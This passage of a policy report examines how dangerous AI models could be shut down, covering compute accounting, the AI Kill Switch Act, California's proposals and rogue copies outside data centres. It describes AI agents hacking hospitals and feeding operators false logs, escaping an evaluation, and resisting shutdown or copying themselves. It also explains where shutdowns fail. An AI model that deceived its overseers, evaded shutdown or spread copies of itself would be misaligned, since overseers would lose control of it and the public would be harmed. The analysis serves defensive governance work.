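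Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors check parts of the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Accounting for chip-hours works much better against training than against serving. A site with 50,000 chips has 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, the remaining 12,000 equal 500 chips running all day. At the same speed per chip, those 500 would need almost five years to repeat Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. But they would fill nearly seven racks, enough to run several copies of a large model.

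Limits on network capacity also hinder training more than running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could not efficiently train a large model together, but they could still answer users in text. Such limits could help enforce a ban on large training runs, but they would not show that a finished model had stopped.

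To monitor every copy of a finished model, inspectors need to know where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart's most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and then watch that data centre closely. The security has to be in place before the model goes into service, since inspectors who arrive later cannot tell whether someone has copied the weights. Whistleblowers could help then, because an employee may know about a copy that no meter or camera would reveal.

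## Who can order a shutdown

Several kinds of company can switch off a large AI model, but few public officials can order them to do it. In the United States, the established powers over a data centre's electricity exist mainly to protect the grid. Congress and California are both considering powers aimed at AI itself. The effect of a shutdown order would depend on which company received it, because each controls a different part of the system.

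### Who controls each switch

| Party | What it can stop | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Training runs, replicas and customer accounts on machines it manages | Cannot stop copies on machines that others manage |
| Cloud company | The servers and accounts it rents out | Cannot stop the model at another cloud company |
| Building operator | Power to particular racks, including backup power | May not know which racks run the model |
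| Utility | The grid supply to a site | Cannot stop on-site generators |
| Grid operator | Usually nothing directly; it instructs utilities and power plants | Its powers cover the grid's reliability |
| Court | Nothing directly; it orders a company or person to act | Somebody has to bring a case |
| Government | Usually nothing directly; it orders a company to act or goes to court | Needs a law that authorises the order |

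The first four can physically stop something, and the last three mostly give orders. A company can also act without an order if its contracts allow it. A building operator that cuts off a paying tenant by mistake may have to pay damages, so it has good reason to wait for a court order, which would give it legal cover.

Federal emergency orders under section 202(c) and the Texas law on large electricity users apply to physical equipment, but an official who wanted to stop a dangerous model when power was plentiful would need a different legal basis.

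### A licensed agent that nobody can switch off

Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its servers.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders do. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

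In this case the developer cannot stop the agent, and the firm does not know that it should stop it. The building operator could cut the power to the racks without relying on the firm's logs. But to the operator, the firm is a verified customer that pays its bills, so somebody would have to persuade the operator to act or get a court order.

The researchers deliberately chose a moderate danger. They argue that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. An agent that robs hospitals is serious enough to stop, but probably wouldn't lead anyone to ignore the law.

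They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough if the need arose tomorrow. They identify five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They consider the courts the realistic route if companies do not act voluntarily, and a grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

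A court can order a named company to switch off particular machines, and can punish it for refusing. In an emergency, an American federal court can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, before it hears the other side. Somebody still has to bring a legal claim, name the right company and produce evidence. If the logs were false, that evidence would have to come from the victims or from network records.

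In the earlier example with five sites, replacing the 45-minute decision with a 24-hour court procedure would lengthen the full halt from about four hours to more than 27. That is slow when an agent is breaking into a new hospital every hour. But the agent in the Brown scenario had already been active for weeks, so discovering it a week earlier would help more than a faster court decision.

The Brown paper is a legal and political assessment of American law, and no real shutdown order has tested its conclusions. It covers models that are serving users and leaves out international coordination. Its main finding still seems sound, because the obstacles it lists are separate and an order could fail at any one of them.

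Courts also deal with harm after it happens. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A judgment in such a case could make companies more careful, but it would come too late to stop an attack in progress.

### When the developer complies

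An order can have a wide effect if the developer obeys it. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. Export controls are designed to regulate who may receive a product, not to shut down a service in an emergency, but this order affected every user because Anthropic controlled access to the models.

That is good evidence that an order works when the company is willing to comply. It is little help in predicting what would happen if a developer refused, or in the Brown scenario, where the developer has no switch for the licensed agent.

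### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would create a federal power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

**Who it covers.** A company is covered if it operates a covered AI system, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. That much would rent 50,000 chips for nearly four weeks at the rate Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay in West Virginia.

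The mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably fall below the $500 million threshold. The agent's developer might well be covered, but could not switch the agent off. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year, so it could try to close this gap by rule. A cloud company that hosts and sells a large model could already meet all three conditions.

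The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities, for cases where there is credible evidence of a risk. The list of required abilities does not mention training, and the text leaves open whether "shut down" covers a training run.

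**Who can give the order, and when.** The homeland security secretary would decide, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down
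- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism
- people lost control of the system, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The second condition is hard to meet, but the fourth doesn't require any harm, so an agent that removed one of its own safety restrictions without permission could meet it on the first day.

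The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The exclusion might therefore cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. A company could argue that it still applied, and the bill does not settle the point.

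After receiving a shutdown order, the company would have to carry it out, tell affected users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then check, for instance by inspecting the site. The company would also have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, because investigators may need both and the order might turn out to be a mistake. A shutdown under this bill would therefore stop replicas but leave the model ready to run again.

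**Appeals.** The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No answer by then would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

**Penalties.** Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. Either fine would require notice and the chance of a hearing first. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay and keep going.

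Another clause could matter more against a very large company. It lets the secretary refer a violation to the attorney general, who can go to federal court even if the violation is only about to happen. So a company that refused to comply would probably end up before a judge under this bill too.

The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

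### California's plans

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not give the state a kill switch, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports.

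He returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on how feasible and effective four changes to state law would be:

- independent auditors stationed inside the large developers' labs
- independent verification of the safety documents that developers file
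- a kill switch for frontier models, with regular independent checks that it works
- a duty to report a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model

The order gave nobody the power to shut down a model, but the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends such a power. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, adds that the state should be able to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

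**The developer acts first.** Large developers would need to work out shutdown protocols with their cloud companies for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would test these protocols regularly, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic account of the report.

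**The state could step in if the developer cannot or will not act.** Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the AI. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

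Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The recommendations would cut this to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Faster reporting could help the state more than the shutdown power, since officials cannot stop an incident they don't know about. The federal bill would also allow 15 days.

Under the federal proposal, DHS could act only after an incident, although some of the incidents on its list are quite minor. California's proposal would let the state act before an incident, but only against a threat of catastrophe or loss of control.

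None of the recommendations is law yet, and California cannot order such a shutdown today. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). That looks unlikely, because the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, according to Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). Bills from the previous session lapsed on 30 November, so lawmakers have to start again.

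The decision will therefore probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January. In November he promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare to carry them out.

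### Which proposals reach the machines

| Proposal | Who gives the order | Who has to act | Reaches power or buildings? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Large companies that operate and offer the model | Not directly | Introduced in July |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Developers, with help from cloud companies | Not directly | Bills drafted; no shutdown power yet |
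| Shutdown conditions for grid connection | Depends on the terms | Building operator or utility | Yes | An idea, with no agreed terms |

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Their paper came out in October, before California's recommendations. Tested protocols with cloud companies address part of this criticism, but it is still unclear who would go to a shared data centre and cut the power if the developer had lost control.

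Conditions on grid connection could fill this gap. A large site usually needs a utility's agreement before it can connect, and a regulator could require a shutdown plan as part of that agreement. Supporters argue that this would add a layer of protection that fails for different reasons from the others. A utility could still cut power by opening a breaker even if tests missed a dangerous ability, a company gave in to competitive pressure, or smugglers got around controls on chips.

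The benefit of a second order depends on how independent the failures are. Suppose an order to the developer fails 10% of the time and an order to cut the power fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both orders fail 3% of the time. But if the power order fails whenever the developer order does, both fail 10% of the time and the second order adds nothing. This could happen if the developer also runs the building and refuses to cooperate.

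A right to disconnect a site from the grid would also leave its generators running. A better condition for grid connection would require the operator to keep somebody on call who can cut the power downstream of the batteries and generators. It could also require up-to-date records of which customers use which racks. The rule would still not cover sites with no grid connection, such as the planned Kilby plant in Texas, and might not apply to sites that are already connected.

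A shutdown condition written by a grid operator could cause a dispute over jurisdiction. Federal regulators rejected PJM's plan for compulsory cuts in demand partly because it intruded on the states' authority. The shutdown condition might face the same objection, so state regulators may be better placed to impose one.

### Objections and replies

Even people who accept that dangerous models should have an off switch disagree about who should control it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who decides to use a kill switch, what it turns off and when using it is justified. The federal bill names the official who decides, but it is weaker on the other two points because it doesn't define "shut down" and allows a harmless loss of control to justify an order.

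**False alarms.** Real emergencies are rare, so even careful officials could make more wrong orders than right ones. Suppose they review 200 serious alerts a year and one is a real emergency. If they recognise real emergencies 95% of the time and misjudge 1% of the harmless alerts, they would order about one justified shutdown and two mistaken ones each year. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones yet.)

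A higher standard of evidence reduces mistaken orders but makes it more likely that officials miss a real emergency. California requires compelling evidence and starts with the mildest measure that works. That seems sensible, because a mistake that disables a model's internet access for an hour does far less harm than one that stops every replica for a week.

**Political abuse.** In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls a government kill switch over an information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also raises constitutional concerns about free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears.

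Under the federal bill, the secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the first appeal. An administration could use those powers to punish a company it disliked, although the bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and a court can review the order. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). That is a fair reply, because a written process is easier to challenge than an improvised one, but the bill would be safer with an expiry date and an early hearing before a judge.

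There is an opposite risk as well. An administration that wants faster AI development might never use the power, even in a real emergency.

**Dependent services.** TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that rely on a model could lose it without warning. The bill partly addresses this. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An older version helps only if the fault is confined to the new one and the user's software works with both. A hospital, for example, would be wise to test its software with both versions in advance.

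A shutdown order would have little effect on copies of a model. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. According to Al Bayan, California's own report concedes that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a similar problem with developers' own systems, which run across many computers with "no single plug to pull".

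These objections are strong against the idea that one official could stop everything at once, but weaker against the duty to build and test a shutdown system. Axios reported on 10 September that OpenAI wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Ten days later, the company's automatic shutdown failed when an agent reached the internet. Regular independent tests might have found that fault, even if no official issued an order.

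Thierer also warns that companies may do just enough to satisfy the rules and stop competing on safety. He expects American developers to lose ground to foreign ones that do not face the same burden. California's answer to the first concern is ongoing testing by licensed auditors, but Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The state's experts therefore suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

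Moran says that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". The $500 million threshold spares small companies most of the cost, but the largest American developers would still face burdens that foreign rivals might avoid.

The bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that the bill is not a hasty reaction to a single incident, which is another fear of critics quoted by Reason.

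## Models running outside known data centres

A developer that obeys a shutdown order can stop every job at its own sites and at its cloud partners, but a copy of the model on other machines will keep running. The weights may have come from an open release or a theft. The copy may run on chips rented under another name, on machines in another country, or on a network of volunteers' computers.

### What one copy needs

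The model with two trillion one-byte weights from the earlier examples fits on seven of the newest chips. A rack of 72 of these chips draws 136 kW, so seven chips and their share of the rack's other equipment draw about 13 kW, as much as 11 American homes use on average. Renting the seven chips would cost about $22 an hour, or $190,000 a year, at the rate Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay in West Virginia.

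A thousand copies would need 7,000 chips and 13 MW of power, and would cost $190 million a year. An operation of that size would be hard to hide from chip suppliers and the local utility, but a single copy would not be.

| Where the copy comes from or runs | Hardware for one copy | Likely trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly released weights | Seven AI chips | Chip purchases |
| Stolen weights | Seven AI chips | The transfer of the weights, if monitoring catches it |
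| Capacity rented under another name | Seven AI chips, owned by a cloud company | Account, payments and network traffic |
| A site in another country | Seven AI chips, or a whole campus for a large service | Power use and satellite images, if the site is large |
| A peer-to-peer network | About 84 gaming cards | Steady traffic between many homes |

**Openly released weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have. Developers could in theory design models that run only on particular hardware, which would make leaked or published weights useless to most people. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of that idea as low, and that of restricting the release in the first place as high.

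**Stolen weights.** Stealing a model's weights creates fewer copies than releasing them openly, but nobody announces where the stolen copies are, and the developer may not know about the theft. The best chance of catching the thief is during the transfer. After that, a government with the weights could run the model in a data centre it already has, where one more busy server would hardly change the site's power use.

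**Rented capacity.** A bill of $22 an hour does not stand out at a cloud company, so the most useful trace is the identity behind the account, but checks on customers' identities are developing too slowly. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could detect a training run split between them by sharing information on how much data each part exchanges and which addresses it contacts. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Replicas that serve users need not contact each other at all, so this method would reveal little about them. A rented copy is still the easiest of the five to stop, because the cloud company can end the job within minutes of identifying the account.

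**Sites in other countries.** A 100 MW site is as visible from space in one country as in another, but an American court or minister cannot simply order a foreign operator to switch off its machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about building new models, so they don't apply to a foreign operator that already has a copy of the weights.

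### Peer-to-peer computing

In a peer-to-peer network, computers coordinate among themselves without a central server. A new computer can join a training run without anyone's approval, and the others check its work with cryptographic proofs. If a machine fails, the rest reorganise and continue. Nobody could order a halt to a fully peer-to-peer run, unlike a run that one company spreads across several sites.

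No training system had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, though some developers had made it their goal. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with around ten billion weights using chips on several continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Their models scored lower on tests than others of the same size, and Meta's two-trillion-weight model is about 200 times larger.

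Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. But protein simulation splits into independent pieces much more easily than a large language model does.

The two-trillion-weight model would need at least 84 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card sat in a different home and held a few of the model's layers, data would have to pass through all 84 homes to produce each word. At 20 milliseconds per hop, that takes about 1.7 seconds a word, or 28 minutes for a 1,000-word answer. The network would work poorly as a chatbot, but it could process many answers at once, so it might suit tasks that nobody is waiting for.

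Each card would draw perhaps 400 watts, too little for a utility to notice. Such a network is vulnerable if anyone can join, because an investigator could join too and would probably see the addresses of at least some other members. Shutting the network down would still mean contacting dozens of households or their internet providers, possibly in many countries, while new members joined.

### How much protection scarce chips give

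Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model for many users still requires specialised chips. These chips are usually in large clusters, and most people cannot afford them. Very fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. Authorities can therefore find and influence most large-scale users even if the weights are public.

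This argument is sound for a service with millions of users. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into computer systems, because one replica can handle many conversations at once and so could run many agents. A mid-sized company or a criminal group could afford the $190,000 a year.

Smaller models weaken the limit further. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released openly in 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. Some of that saving probably comes from smaller models, which also need less computing to run.

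The newest and largest models will probably stay concentrated in big data centres, since the owners of those centres can also adopt any more efficient method. But a model that needs a rack of servers today may have an equally capable successor that runs on a desktop computer a few years later. The shortage of chips therefore delays the spread of any particular dangerous ability but doesn't permanently prevent it.

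### RAND's three global responses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI system escaped human control, copied itself around the world and became an imminent threat to humanity.

He chose options that could conceivably have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. The three that qualified were an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system.

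| Option | Why it might not work | Cost or danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Buildings shield equipment to an unknown degree, and nobody can find out without a real explosion | Severe damage to power grids and communications; other countries might mistake it for a nuclear attack |
| Internet shutdown | The network has few central points, and the AI might find other routes | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure |
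| Specialised AI tools | They do not exist yet and might lose to the rogue system | People might lose control of the tools as well |

An electromagnetic pulse makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. That is doubtful, since the defenders would lose their own computers and electricity. Vermeer thinks a pulse may not be viable. He adds that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

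An internet shutdown could slow the system's spread but would not remove the copies already running. People would then have to find and delete those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer rates the AI tools as more likely to work, though highly speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue system needs. The other would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Defenders could give such a tool whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue system might be impossible to control.

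He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a system that has already spread worldwide. He also concludes that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis to make other responses possible, and that preventing such a spread matters most because no good remedy exists.

The study supports the claim that no single country has a reliable way to stop an AI everywhere at once. It is a preliminary analysis by one researcher and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, so it does not prove that nobody can switch off an AI.

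*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so an early mistake about the source could misdirect the whole response. The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely that is.

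### An international off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants governments to prepare before such a crisis. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI activities worldwide, for decades if necessary. The switch could have several levels, so that a moderate danger would not require stopping everything.

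Under a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, for example, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest new training runs and monitors medium-sized ones. Members would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

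The draft sets its training limits in total arithmetic operations: 10²² for monitoring and 10²⁴ for the ban. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take:

- 10²² ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach the monitoring limit
- 100 times as long, or about five years, to reach the banned size

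An unmonitored cluster could thus do some training that ought to be monitored, but this would be a very slow way to break the ban. Running a finished model would be much easier. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the two-trillion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement mainly to prevent dangerous training, and they acknowledge that controlling an existing dangerous model would take more invasive measures.

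The plan assumes that authorities can find nearly all the chips and bring them into known buildings. Scher and colleagues think counting only new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking shipments as technically ready, but give moving chips into declared data centres a medium rating and location tracking built into the chips a low one.

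Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If the computing needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Eventually it would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

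Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. A few dozen advanced factories produce them, and rival countries could check from outside whether a factory had stopped. The pause would not affect chips already in use.

The biggest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will for such an agreement, and that it would mean giving up useful technology and creating powers a government could abuse. Barnett and Scher do not say how widely a model could spread before an off switch stopped being feasible. The plan is most convincing if it is built early, because a few thousand large buildings are much easier to find than every server that can hold a model.

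### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban. They expect that if one country seemed close to building an AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals would threaten to disable the project, and that this threat would deter every country from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

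The idea assumes that a dangerous project needs a huge data centre that rivals can find and its owner cannot adequately protect. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to know where advanced chips are, so that terrorists and other rogue actors cannot collect enough of them. To limit the danger, they propose giving clear warnings about how each side would respond, using inspections to tell threatening projects from ordinary services, and building data centres far from cities.

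**Detection.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot see enough of each other's AI development, because chips and buildings are visible but better algorithms are not. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. A country might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless cloud project by mistake. Spreading development over many laboratories and sites would make both errors more likely.

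An attack on an AI project could start a wider war, particularly if the target misjudged why it was attacked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as a serious drawback of deterrence, although it says an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of conflict. It also concludes that deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make projects harder to police.

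*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the approach against its critics. It rightly points out that states may threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so rules that reduce misunderstandings could help. But deterrence is aimed at governments with large projects to lose. It offers little against someone running a stolen model on seven rented chips, who may be unknown and have no data centre to threaten.

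Barnett and Scher also point out that AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep criminals from stealing the weights, yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects. A developer that improved its security against thieves could make rival governments more nervous, because they would see less of its work.
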